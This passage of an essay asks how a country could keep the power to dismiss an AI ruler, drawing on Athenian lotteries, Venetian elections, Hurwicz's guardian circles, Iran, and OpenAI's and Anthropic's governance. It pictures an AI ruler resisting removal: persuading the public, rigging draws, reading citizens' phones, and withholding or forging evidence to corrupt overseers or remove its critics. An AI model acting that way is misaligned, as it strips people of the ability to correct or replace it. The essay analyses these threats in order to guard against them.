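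Choosing a panel by lot defends against targeted capture but not against mass persuasion, because an AI that shapes the news doesn't need to know who will be on the panel. If it raised public support for keeping it in power from 45% to 55%, its chance of surviving a vote by a panel of 101 would rise from 16% to 84%. The persuasion experiments found shifts of about this size after a single conversation, though in ratings of agreement rather than votes.

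Requiring a supermajority makes dismissal easier to block, for a panel as for permanent holders. If dismissal needs 17 of the 25 members, nine can block it, and with 30% of the population captured, a panel will have at least nine captured members about a third of the time. But the supermajority also lowers the chance that captured members can force a dismissal by themselves, from 1.7% under a simple majority to about 0.01%.

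After the draw, the panel is an ordinary committee, and a briber who could see its votes could make the same nearly free offers to pay for decisive votes. So the vote should be secret and held soon after the draw.

### A morning's notice in Athens

According to Conover's *Rethinking Anti-Corruption Reforms*, ancient Athens drew juries of more than 500 from a pool of 6,000 on the morning of the trial. This left bribers very little time, and even someone who had already bribed 1,800 of the pool would have had practically no chance of a majority of the jury.

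Aristotle describes the draw's many safeguards in detail in *The Athenian Constitution*. Jurors put tickets bearing their names into chests, and an official drew black and white dice to decide which tickets to accept. Each successful juror then drew a counter that assigned him to a court, and carried a staff in that court's colour so that he couldn't enter a different one. The Athenians also drew lots for the magistrates, the man in charge of the water-clock and the men who counted the votes. They even drew lots for the man who hung up the tickets, because someone who held that job permanently might learn to tamper with them.

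Jurors voted with bronze balls, hiding the part that showed which side they favoured. They collected their pay only after voting, which would have made it harder to bribe them to abstain.

The Athenians had reason to guard their juries against bribery. Aristotle names Anytus, a general on trial for losing Pylos, as the first man to bribe one. In the fifth century BC, according to the legal historian Lanni, the courts seated jurors in the order they queued until the benches were full, so a defendant could have sent his friends early. The courts adopted the daily random draw in the fourth century. Conover notes that Athenians continued to complain of corrupt courts, and there is evidence that political clubs could still arrange bribes.

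How long people serve seems to matter as well as how they are chosen. Aristotle reports that the Council used to approve plans for public buildings and award the contract for the goddess Athena's robe, until people suspected it of favouritism and a jury chosen by lot took over. Athens also chose the Council by lot, but its members served for a year.

Athens also had something close to the power to dismiss a ruler. Ten times a year the citizens voted on whether their elected generals were doing their duty. A general who lost that vote went on trial before a jury, and returned to his post if the jury acquitted him. For an AI ruler, the nine holders could bring the charge and a panel chosen by lot could decide it. The mining company would then have to capture both bodies to remove a good AI, but a bad AI could survive by capturing either one.

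In 406 BC the Athenians condemned the generals who had just won the sea battle of Arginusae. According to Aristotle, speakers had stirred up the people's anger, and the verdict covered all ten generals together, although some had not fought in the battle and others had needed rescuing themselves. The citizens' Assembly gave this verdict, so it isn't direct evidence against juries chosen by lot, but a jury drawn from the same angry citizens would probably have agreed with it.

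### What a panel can judge in a week

Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, thinks that lots are better suited to catching corruption than to filling a legislature, which is how most of their modern advocates want to use them. Powerful interests can't influence who is drawn. They also have little hold over people with no political career to advance, and ordinary citizens don't share the blind spots of political insiders. Somebody could still try to bribe or threaten a panel member, and although Bagg considers these methods easier to police, that is less reassuring if the AI runs the police.

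His main worry about a legislature drawn by lot is that writing laws well takes years of training, and whoever provides the training can steer the legislators. Shorter terms make this worse, because newcomers depend more on their briefings. So he would instead give a panel of citizens a narrow yes-or-no question about one official decision, with the standard of proof fixed in advance. Openly partisan advocates would argue each side, and the panel would finish within days or weeks.

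A panel voting yes or no on whether an AI should go on ruling would have to judge the AI's whole record, and would depend on whoever explained it. It could more easily answer a narrower question, such as whether the AI had falsified last year's unemployment figures or cancelled the compulsory drill in which people run the payment network. The constitution could therefore list the offences that end an AI's rule and leave the panel to decide whether the AI had committed one. Bagg observes that people can often tell that something violates the public interest without being able to say what the public interest is.

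A list of offences would not cover a ruler that governed badly without committing any of them, and a capable AI could learn exactly where the limits were. A panel also hears only the cases that somebody brings, so it does little to help people notice errors.

### How Venice elected its doge

Venice combined lots with voting to choose its head of state, the doge, from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797. The Great Council drew 30 of its members by lot, and a second draw reduced them to nine. The nine elected 40 people, each of whom needed seven approvals. A draw cut the 40 to 12, the 12 elected 25, and another draw cut the 25 to nine. Those nine elected 45, and a last draw cut the 45 to 11. The 11 elected the 41 people who chose the doge, who needed at least 25 of their votes.

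In *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, Molinari (2020) suggests that the procedure was designed to stop any one family or clique from gaining permanent control. The Venetians also shut the voters away to protect them from fraud and bribes.

Two computer scientists worked out how well the procedure resists corruption. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, asked what share of a large electorate an attacker would have to corrupt to get a given chance of success. They assumed two factions whose members never changed sides, and compared the Venetian rules with a majority vote and with drawing a single ballot from an urn. Their formula gives these figures:

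| Chance of success the attacker wants | Majority vote | Venetian rules | One ballot drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Just over 50% | 23% | 10% |
| 90% | Just over 50% | 77% | 90% |

In a majority vote, an attacker's chance of winning jumps from zero to certainty once they control more than half the voters. When lots are used, the chance rises gradually. Someone who controls 30% of the electorate has about a 19% chance under the Venetian rules and a 30% chance if a single ballot drawn by lot decides. Mowbray and Gollmann conclude that the choice of method depends on whether one is more afraid of attackers who control few voters or many.

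A country with an AI ruler has to fear both small and large attackers. The mining company is a small one, which would have a chance under a lottery but none under a majority vote. The AI might be a large one. If it had swayed 55% of the electors, it would be certain to win a majority vote but would win only about 58% of the time under the Venetian rules. Those rules improve the odds of removing a bad ruler, but not enough to rely on.

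The Venetian rules also forced the factions to bargain. Each member of the next college needed the approval of seven of the first nine electors, so a faction with six of the nine could not fill it alone. In an electorate of 480, roughly its size in 1268, a minority of 138 was more likely than not to reach a stage where the majority had to bargain with it.

Mowbray and Gollmann found that a simpler version, alternating between colleges of nine and 45, gives almost identical results in seven rounds. They suspect that Venice kept the longer ceremony as "security theatre", a public show that the electors took the choice seriously and would obey whoever won. Some ceremony might also help in dismissing an AI ruler, since a dismissal depends on thousands of officials accepting it.

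### A lottery weighted by votes

Drawing a single ballot is the simplest weighted lottery. Each of the nine holders writes "keep" or "dismiss" on a slip, and an official draws one slip and carries out the choice written on it. If six holders write "dismiss", the AI is dismissed with probability 6/9.

This defeats Dal Bó's scheme of paying only for decisive votes, because a weighted lottery leaves the briber no votes to spare. Let *θ* be what each holder loses if a bad AI stays. A vote to keep it raises its chance of staying by one ninth, whatever the other eight do, so the vote costs the holder *θ*/9. The briber has to offer each holder slightly more than that, and buying all nine costs

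9 × *θ*/9 = *θ*.

If *θ* is $100,000, the briber pays each holder about $11,100, or $100,000 in total, compared with $9 for a majority vote with open ballots. Promising to pay only the holder whose slip is drawn doesn't save money, because one slip is always drawn and its owner will want the full $100,000. If the votes are secret, each holder wants to be paid the full *θ* if the AI stays, so buying all nine costs $900,000.

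With open votes, the price of buying every holder is 9*θ* multiplied by the chance that a single dissenter would get the AI dismissed. Under majority rule that chance is zero, so the votes are almost free. If any one holder can dismiss the AI, the chance is 1 and the price is $900,000. Under the lottery, the chance is 1/9 and the price is $100,000. But the mining company gets the same chance of removing a good AI by buying just one holder. Any weighting that makes it more expensive to protect a bad ruler therefore also makes it more likely that a single captured holder can remove a good one.

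Under the lottery, a ruler whom most holders reject may survive. If seven of the nine vote to dismiss the AI, it still has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of staying. The lottery also loses most of the benefit of having nine judges. If each holder is right 80% of the time, a majority vote has a 98% chance of removing a bad ruler and a 2% chance of removing a good one. Under the lottery, those chances are 80% and 20%, the same as with a single holder, because in effect one holder decides and nobody finds out which until everyone has voted.

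Frequent lotteries would soon remove a ruler that seven of the nine holders reject, since its chance of surviving three draws is about 1%. But if the mining company has bought one holder and the other eight rightly support the AI, monthly lotteries would give the AI only a 24% chance of lasting a year. A weighted lottery should therefore probably be rare, and held only after some other body has found a serious reason for it.

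### Dismissal whatever the ruler does

If a lottery decides dismissal without any vote, the only people left to bribe are those who run the draw. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of dismissal every year. Its expected time in office is then 1/0.1, or ten years. It has a 35% chance of surviving ten draws and a 12% chance of surviving 20.

If a lottery decided when the AI was dismissed, nobody could threaten it with dismissal or promise to spare it, so nobody could become the effective sovereign by holding the power to dismiss. The country would also get regular practice at changing rulers and would have to keep successors ready.

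But the lottery is as likely to remove a good ruler as a bad one. If a bad ruler's harm becomes irreversible after five years, the lottery has a 41% chance of removing that ruler by then. If half of all the AIs that take office are bad, the country can expect to spend half its time under bad rule over the long run, with or without the lottery. The lottery does change how the bad years are distributed, because without any way to remove a ruler, a single bad choice could last for ever.

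Random dismissal works better as a backstop, though it still removes good rulers as well as bad ones. Suppose honest holders remove a bad ruler with probability 0.5 each year and never remove a good one. Without a lottery, the country soon gets a good ruler and keeps it. With the 10% annual lottery added, good rulers last only ten years on average, and the country spends about 15% of its time under bad ones. A 2% lottery would reduce that share to about 4%. But if somebody had captured the holders, leaving the 2% lottery as the only way to remove a ruler, the average wait would be 50 years.

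### Riker's random veto

The American political scientist William Riker defended democracy as a rather haphazard veto. He started from the premise that voting often can't reveal what a group wants. Suppose the nine holders are choosing between keeping the present AI, installing a rival AI and returning to elected government. Three rank the options in that order. Three prefer the rival, then elected government, then the present AI. The last three prefer elected government, then the present AI, then the rival.

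Six of the nine then prefer the present AI to the rival, six prefer the rival to elected government, and six prefer elected government to the present AI. Whatever they choose, two-thirds of them would prefer something else, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides who rules. If they first choose between the two replacements, the rival wins and then loses to the present AI, which stays in power. If they first choose between the two AIs, the present one wins and then loses to elected government.

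Riker thought most politics was like this, so he gave up the idea that elections express a popular will. He settled for "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto", which could still help prevent tyranny and make officials responsive. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2021) takes the quoted words from a book by the political scientist John Mueller.

In *Democracy and social choice*, Coleman and Ferejohn (1986) objected that a random veto holds nobody to account. If officials are as likely to lose office after governing well as after governing badly, the prospect of losing it gives them no reason to govern well. In John Ferejohn's other work, voters control an officeholder by setting a standard, which a random veto does not do.

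The objection is decisive against pure random dismissal, but less so against what Riker had in mind. *Can Populism Be Defended?*, an article on his theory, explains that by "arbitrary" he meant that the result depends on the voting method as well as on what people want, not that it is random or even unpredictable. An official whom nearly everyone detests will lose under almost any method.

A veto can be partly random and still give a ruler some incentive to govern well, provided that bad conduct raises the risk of dismissal. If a good AI faced a 5% chance of dismissal each year and a bad one 30%, the good one would last 20 years on average and the bad one just over three. An AI that wanted to stay would then have a strong reason to govern well, even though nobody could predict whether it would be dismissed in a given year. If both faced a 17% chance, it would have no such reason. The risk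 of dismissal wouldn't motivate a corrigible AI that didn't mind leaving, but unequal risks would still remove bad rulers sooner on average.

### Why a coin toss might keep the peace

The political scientist Adam Przeworski defends choosing rulers by lottery, though he accepts that it gives them no electoral reason to behave well. He argues in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* that even a coin toss could pass Popper's test of removing governments without bloodshed, because people who expect another turn have a reason not to fight.

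Suppose two factions want different AIs to govern, and a fair coin decides between them each term. The winning side gets 70 of every 100 units the state shares out, and the losers get 30. Both sides value everything after the current term as much as nine more terms, in which they expect 50 on average. The losers can then expect 30 + 9 × 50 = 480 if they wait. If they rebel, with an even chance of taking all 1,000 units for good, they can expect 500 minus their losses from the war. They will wait if they would lose more than 20 in a war. The winners can expect 70 + 9 × 50 = 520 if they hold the next toss on time, so they would also rather hold it than provoke a war.

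The peace depends on the losers having a real chance next time. If their chance of winning each toss were only one in ten, waiting would be worth 336 to them, and they would rebel unless a war cost more than 164.

Instead of tossing coins, the two factions could sign a treaty that permanently divided everything between them. Przeworski replies that no treaty can cover every situation. Whoever controls the matters it leaves out can use them to grow stronger, until they no longer need to keep to the treaty. That seems even more likely with an AI ruler, which would constantly make decisions that the treaty's drafters had not foreseen.

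His argument works better for the human factions than for the AI. A dismissed AI that will never return to office gains nothing by waiting. If it commands police drones, it may also lose very little by fighting. It would accept the toss only if it was corrigible or if the holders had already used their keys to disarm it.

Przeworski thinks that voting provides information a coin toss can't. The count shows roughly who would win a war, so the losers learn that rebellion is hopeless and the winners learn how much resistance to expect if they go too far. He adds that votes no longer show this once fighting depends more on professionals and technology than on numbers. If an AI controlled a country's weapons, nine million votes against it would show how unpopular it was but not whether anyone could remove it.

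In Przeworski's data, democracies were most stable when the head of government changed more often than once every five years but less often than once every two. A lottery with a 10% chance of dismissal each year would be slower, removing a ruler after ten years on average. His later definition of democracy, in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, requires that people be free to choose their governments and to remove them, so a country ruled by lottery alone would not qualify.

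### Rigging the draw

A lottery that decides who rules becomes a target for capture. Bagg thinks lotteries are unusually hard to rig because they are so simple and open. But Aristotle reports that Athens used to fill some offices by lot within each local district, and had to move most of these draws to larger units because the districts were selling the posts.

A member of Venice's Great Council originally drew the lots for the doge's election, but from 1328 a boy drew them. On election day the youngest member of the inner council went to pray at St Mark's Basilica and chose the first boy he saw afterwards. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy to cheat and sent him to the right place at the right time. They suggest having several councillors choose the place at the last minute.

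Eddie Tipton rigged draws in several American state lotteries between 2005 and 2011. He worked in information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association and wrote software for the machines that picked the winning numbers. On three dates a year, if some other conditions held, his code cut the possible results to a list short enough for someone to buy a ticket for each. Friends and relatives collected prizes. Investigators caught him because a shop's security camera recorded him buying a ticket worth $16.5 million in December 2010. He pleaded guilty in 2017, and a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison.

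The machines drew fairly on almost all other days, so past results would have looked random to anyone who checked them. An AI that supplied the software for choosing panels could likewise run fair draws for years and rig only the one that mattered. Nobody could tell from the 25 names alone whether the draw had been fair.

The best reply is publicly verifiable randomness, which means producing the random number so that anyone can check that no single party chose it. Suppose a judge, a trade union and a foreign university each pick a number from 0 to 99. They add the three numbers and keep the last two digits, so 62, 91 and 15 make 168, which gives 68. As long as one of them picks at random and the others can't see that number before choosing their own, every result from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Mowbray and Gollmann mention methods of this kind, in which one honest source is enough.

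All three first publish scrambled versions of their numbers and reveal the numbers afterwards, as Accord's jurors do with their votes, so that nobody can choose a number after seeing the others. A dishonest participant who reveals last can still work out the result and refuse to reveal if they dislike it. If 10% of results suit them and a refusal leads to a fresh draw, one refusal raises their chance of a suitable result from 10% to 19%. Secret sharing can prevent this, because outsiders who already hold shares of the missing number can recover it.

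For random dismissal, the rule could be that the AI is dismissed if the result is below 10. For a panel, the country would publish two things before the draw: a numbered list of citizens and a rule for turning much larger random numbers into places on the list. Anybody with a laptop could then repeat the calculation and confirm the 25 names.

A fair draw can still produce a corrupt panel if the list of eligible people is corrupt. According to Conover, the Athenians re-enrolled every citizen in the mid-fourth century BC because they feared that resident foreigners had got onto the rolls through corrupt trials. An AI whose ministries kept the register could leave out its critics. It could also gain if people were allowed to decline to serve. Suppose it has captured 30% of the population, and all of them accept while only half of everyone else does. Captured people then make up 46% of those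 willing to serve, and their chance of a majority on a panel of 25 rises from under 2% to about 35%. Bagg would make service compulsory for a related reason, since volunteers are seldom typical of the population.

A public calculation also lets bribers work out who is on the panel, so its members lose the protection of anonymity. Cryptography offers a partial solution. Each citizen can combine a secret key with the public random number to learn privately whether they were drawn. Nobody else knows until they vote, when they can prove that they were drawn. The Algorand blockchain chooses its committees in much this way. But an AI that could read the citizens' phones would find out as soon as they did, so the keys would have to be on devices that it didn't build and couldn't access.

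## Who can dismiss the dismissers?

Suppose the mining company has captured five of the nine holders. To remove them, the country might set up a court of five judges that can dismiss a corrupt holder with three votes. But the company can capture judges too, so the judges need overseers, who need overseers of their own, and so on without end.

The Roman satirist Juvenal asked who would guard the guards a husband sets over his wife. Centuries earlier, a character in Plato's *Republic* had called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) accepted that an endless chain of guards would make rules unenforceable, since "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". But he observed that people keep many rules fairly well, so something must usually end the chain.

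Adding overseers can make capture easier. Without the court, the company had to capture five holders. If three judges can dismiss any holder and name the replacement, it has to capture only those three judges. If the judges can dismiss holders but not replace them, three captured judges can protect a bad AI by emptying five seats, because the four remaining holders can't reach the threshold. It would be safer to fill each empty seat immediately by lot and to limit how many holders the court can remove in a year.

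### Stopping at the whole people

Hurwicz's main answer was elections. He imagined corrupt officials overseen by equally corrupt elected supervisors. Voters can remove the supervisors, which gives the supervisors a selfish reason to keep the officials honest. The voters are the top guardians, even though the officials at the bottom police them. The arrangement doesn't require anyone in the chain to be virtuous, as long as voting is free.

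Citizens could likewise vote each year on whether to keep the nine holders. Ten million people are very hard to bribe or threaten, and they can more easily judge whether a holder took a bribe than whether the AI's pension policy is sound.

A secret ballot makes it harder to dismiss only the corrupt holders, because it hides who voted to keep a bad AI. The public could dismiss all nine together, but that would punish the honest ones too. Suppose the public recognises a bad decision half the time and then dismisses everyone, and that losing the post costs each holder $200,000. A holder who would have accepted a $100,000 bribe now wants another $100,000 to cover that risk, so bribing five holders costs about $1 million instead of $500,000.

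Hurwicz wrote that stopping the regress takes "merely an aroused public", but a public that gets its news from the AI's ministries may never be aroused. If ten million people could follow the AI's conduct closely, the country would also have less need for nine holders of the power to dismiss it. The public is probably more useful as a last resort against plainly corrupt holders than as a regular supervisor.

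### Three guards in a circle

Hurwicz also described a way to stop the regress without making the people the final watchers. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so every guard has a watcher and three guards are enough.

He attached the condition that watching must make the watched guard truthful. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a guard gains 40 by selling out and loses 100 if caught, and an honest watcher catches a corrupt guard half the time. If all three guards are honest, one who sold out would lose 50 on average and gain only 40, so they stay honest. But a corrupt watcher catches nobody. If all three are corrupt, they have no reason to change, because a guard who turned honest would give up 40 and avoid no penalty. The same circle is therefore stable whether all three guards are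 honest or all three are corrupt.

Someone who stays honest whatever they are offered can break the pattern of corruption. Hurwicz called such people "intervenors" if they also have the power, money or standing to discourage corruption in others. If guard 3 is an intervenor, guard 2 has to behave, and then so does guard 1. Hurwicz thought that intervenors existed but were rare, and that well-run societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them.

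Ambition can also motivate people to expose corruption. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Senior judicial officials eventually ran a sting operation and had the members arrested, which helped the officials' own careers. A prosecutor might expose captured holders of the dismissal power for the same reason, provided the AI doesn't decide who gets promoted.

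### Iran's Assembly of Experts

Iran has almost exactly this kind of circle. The Supreme Leader commands the armed forces and appoints the head of the judiciary. The Assembly of Experts, 88 clerics whom voters elect for eight-year terms, chooses the Leader and can dismiss him if he becomes unable to do his job or turns out to lack the qualifications for it. The six clerics on the Guardian Council decide who may stand for the Assembly, and the Leader appoints those six.

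The Assembly has never dismissed a Leader. Ali Khamenei held the office from 1989, and by the end of his rule every member of the Assembly had passed a screening by the Guardian Council's clerics, whom he had appointed. These clerics barred Hassan Rouhani, a former president who had sat in the Assembly for more than twenty years, from running in its 2024 election. From 2016 to 2024, Ahmad Jannati chaired both the Guardian Council and the Assembly.

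The constitution lets the Assembly change the rules for its own election, so its members could lawfully take the screening away from the Council. But members who got their seats through the screening have little reason to do so.

Khamenei left office only when American and Israeli strikes killed him in February 2026. The Assembly chose his son Mojtaba as his successor the following month, reportedly under pressure from the Revolutionary Guards, the most powerful branch of the armed forces. Mojtaba inherited the power to appoint the six clerics.

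Iran's system also includes voters, but they can choose only among candidates whom the Leader's appointees have approved, so it doesn't meet Hurwicz's condition of free voting. The case therefore counts against any circle that includes the ruler. An AI ruler could gain the same advantage without appointing anybody if its software ran the background checks on people who wanted to become holders or to oversee them.

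### Short terms and the Council of Ten

A country could also replace its holders before anyone has time to capture them. Suppose the mining company has a 5% chance each month of capturing any given holder, who then stays captured until leaving office. If all nine start together and serve for a year, the company has about a 40% chance of controlling at least five by the end. If they serve for three months, the chance is below 0.5%.

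But short terms would make the dismissers depend more on briefings, as Bagg warned about legislators drawn by lot. A briber can also promise a well-paid job after the term ends, and a shorter term brings that reward closer. Somebody also has to choose the replacements, so the regress returns unless the country chooses them by lot or by popular vote.

Venice relied heavily on short terms. The Great Council, the assembly of the city's noblemen, set up the Council of Ten in 1310 to deal with a failed coup. The Ten were supposed to sit for a couple of months, but the Great Council kept extending their mandate and made the body permanent in the 1330s. Members served for one year and could not immediately serve another. Three of them acted as heads for a month at a time, during which they had to keep out of society so that nobody could bribe them or pass them gossip.

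In October 1457 the Ten forced out Francesco Foscari, who had been doge for 34 years. He was 84 and had stopped attending to business after his exiled son died. By law a doge needed the consent of his six councillors and the Great Council to abdicate, and Foscari refused to go on the Ten's word alone. He gave in when they threatened to confiscate his property, and he died about a week later. One of the Ten's three heads at the time was Jacopo Loredan, whose family had long feuded with the Foscari.

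The Ten could evidently dismiss a ruler who didn't want to leave. But they did so by taking over a power that belonged to a larger body, and short terms did not stop a family rival from holding a key post that month. Short terms also didn't bring in many new people. A fairly small group of leading nobles moved between the Ten, the doge's councillors and other high offices, so someone who left the Ten often took another powerful post and later returned.

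During the sixteenth century the Ten and an extra group of nobles called the *zonta* took over much of the city's finance and foreign policy. By then the members of the *zonta* needed the Great Council's votes every year. In 1582 the Great Council refused to elect enough candidates, so the *zonta* disappeared and much of the business went back to the Senate.

This is good evidence for having a large outside body, particularly one that can curb the dismissers just by declining to renew them. The Great Council didn't have to prove that anyone was corrupt or send soldiers to arrest them. But it was slow, acting 125 years after Foscari's removal. It also excluded most of the people, because only a few per cent of Venetians were noble.

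### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The nearest modern cases concern the humans who direct AI companies. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its board could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. Investors had no say. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving the public no details.

Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of staff shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman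 agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

Nobody questioned that OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. But it couldn't make the dismissal last, because most of the company's value was in people who could walk out. In Hurwicz's terms, the board won the game that the rules describe but lost the "true game", which includes everything the players can actually do.

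So staff and investors dismissed the board, though nobody had appointed them as guardians. They had this power because they were hard to replace. This fits Popper's view that even rulers depend on other people's cooperation, but it is not an encouraging answer to the regress, because people who are hard to replace can protect a bad chief executive as easily as a good one. Which of these happened at OpenAI is still disputed. A law firm's review later found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, but that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal.

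An AI ruler could have similar support. If the hospital directors and the heads of the banks threatened to resign unless the AI came back, five holders with a valid vote might last no longer than OpenAI's board did. They would have a better chance if they published their evidence with the decision and had a successor ready to start. OpenAI's board went through two interim chief executives in three days. A law against reinstating a ruler on condition that the holders resign would also help.

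OpenAI has since gained more conventional outside overseers. It reorganised in October 2025 under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both are elected, so voters are now indirectly at the top of the chain of oversight. But a person quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement so that it could sell its shares to the public at a good price.

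### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic divides the power over its board among several groups. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. In 2023 the trustees could elect some of the directors, and the number they could elect was to increase gradually, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

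Under the 2023 terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who described the design called this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treated it as a reason to doubt that the trust had much power. In early October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the company's charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust. The means of ending it therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

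Later that month Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Group | What it can decide | When its power ends |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Elect and remove a majority of the directors | No expiry date |
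| Seven co-founders, through one share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | When fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of the same vote while the founders' share exists | No expiry date |
| Employees other than the founders | Vote on certain limited matters | Not tied to the founders' share |

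Any four of the seven founders can outvote every other shareholder on general matters, because a majority of the founders directs their combined 50.1% of the vote. If no four agree, that 50.1% is split in the same proportions as the public's votes, so the public decides.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On that reading, control of the company is circular, because the trustees choose most of the directors, the directors supervise the chief executive, and the chief executive is one of the seven founders who can overrule the trustees with the employees' help.

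As in Iran's circle, the person at the top has some control over the people who oversee his overseers, but he has much less than the Leader does. He needs other founders and the employees to agree, and he doesn't appoint the trustees, who elect their own successors. The override also has a legitimate purpose, because without it somebody who captured the trustees could replace most of the board, and nobody inside the company could do anything about it.

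The employees are supposed to make the override hard to abuse, but events at OpenAI suggest they might not. More than nine in ten employees there sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's staff could behave differently, but they too work for the executives, and most of them own shares that would lose value in a public fight.

Much like the nine holders, the trustees can change who is in charge but can't give orders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies them any authority over strategy or daily management. They can also lose power through vacancies, as South Korea's court did. According to loops, the trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats before the share offering, but one of the four had been empty since May. That left its directors with three votes out of six, and the chief executive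 could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust itself was also one member short.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms. If one group comes up for election each year, no single election can replace most of the board. This protects against a hostile takeover, but it would also slow shareholders trying to correct a bad board.

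The filing covers the possibility that the trust's share ends up with someone who doesn't care about the company's mission. The directors would still have a legal duty to follow the company's public benefit purpose. The regress would then end with the courts, which can act only if someone with the right to sue does so.

Anthropic's arrangement has not yet faced a dispute like the one at OpenAI, so it is weak evidence that circles work. It does show that a circle can be built in which the executive holds only part of one link. A country with an AI ruler could leave the ruler out of the circle entirely.

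### One adviser for every guard

Suppose that in one country the nine holders can dismiss the AI, a court can dismiss holders, a citizens' panel can dismiss judges, and the holders can dismiss panel members who take bribes. The AI has no formal role in any of these dismissals. But all three bodies use it to search bank records and phone logs for signs of corruption, because it is much better at this than they are.

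In the earlier example, a guard gained 40 by selling out and lost 100 if caught, so the circle held as long as watchers caught at least 40% of corrupt guards. If the AI quietly leaves out some of the evidence, and the share caught falls from 50% to 35%, a guard who sells out loses only 35 on average, which is less than the 40 gained. All three bodies then have a reason to sell out, though nobody has bribed or threatened any of their watchers.

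If everyone is purely self-interested, the AI could corrupt all three groups by misleading only the court. Holders who have little to fear from a badly advised court take bribes. Corrupt holders don't pursue corrupt panel members, so the panel takes bribes too, and then the judges have nothing to fear from the panel. Honest people would limit the damage, because a panel that refused every bribe would still deter judges from taking them. But honest judges who were badly informed would still miss the corrupt holders.

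An AI ruler that advised all the bodies could also cause too many dismissals. It could give the court forged evidence against the five holders most likely to vote against it, and warn the panel that any judge who hesitated had probably taken a bribe. Each body would believe it was doing its job, and the AI would lose its five strongest critics. A rule that nobody may lose their seat solely on evidence from the AI would make this harder.

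Sharing the AI is an advantage if it is honest. Better searches might raise the rate at which watchers catch corrupt guards to 80%, which would deter bribes worth up to 80. But the bodies can't tell from the AI's reports whether it is honest.

Each body therefore needs some evidence that doesn't pass through the ruler, from sources such as its own auditors with direct access to the banks or an independently built AI. The same applies inside AI companies. If Anthropic's trustees, directors and employees all relied on Claude to tell them what the company and its models were doing, a flaw in Claude could mislead all of them at once.
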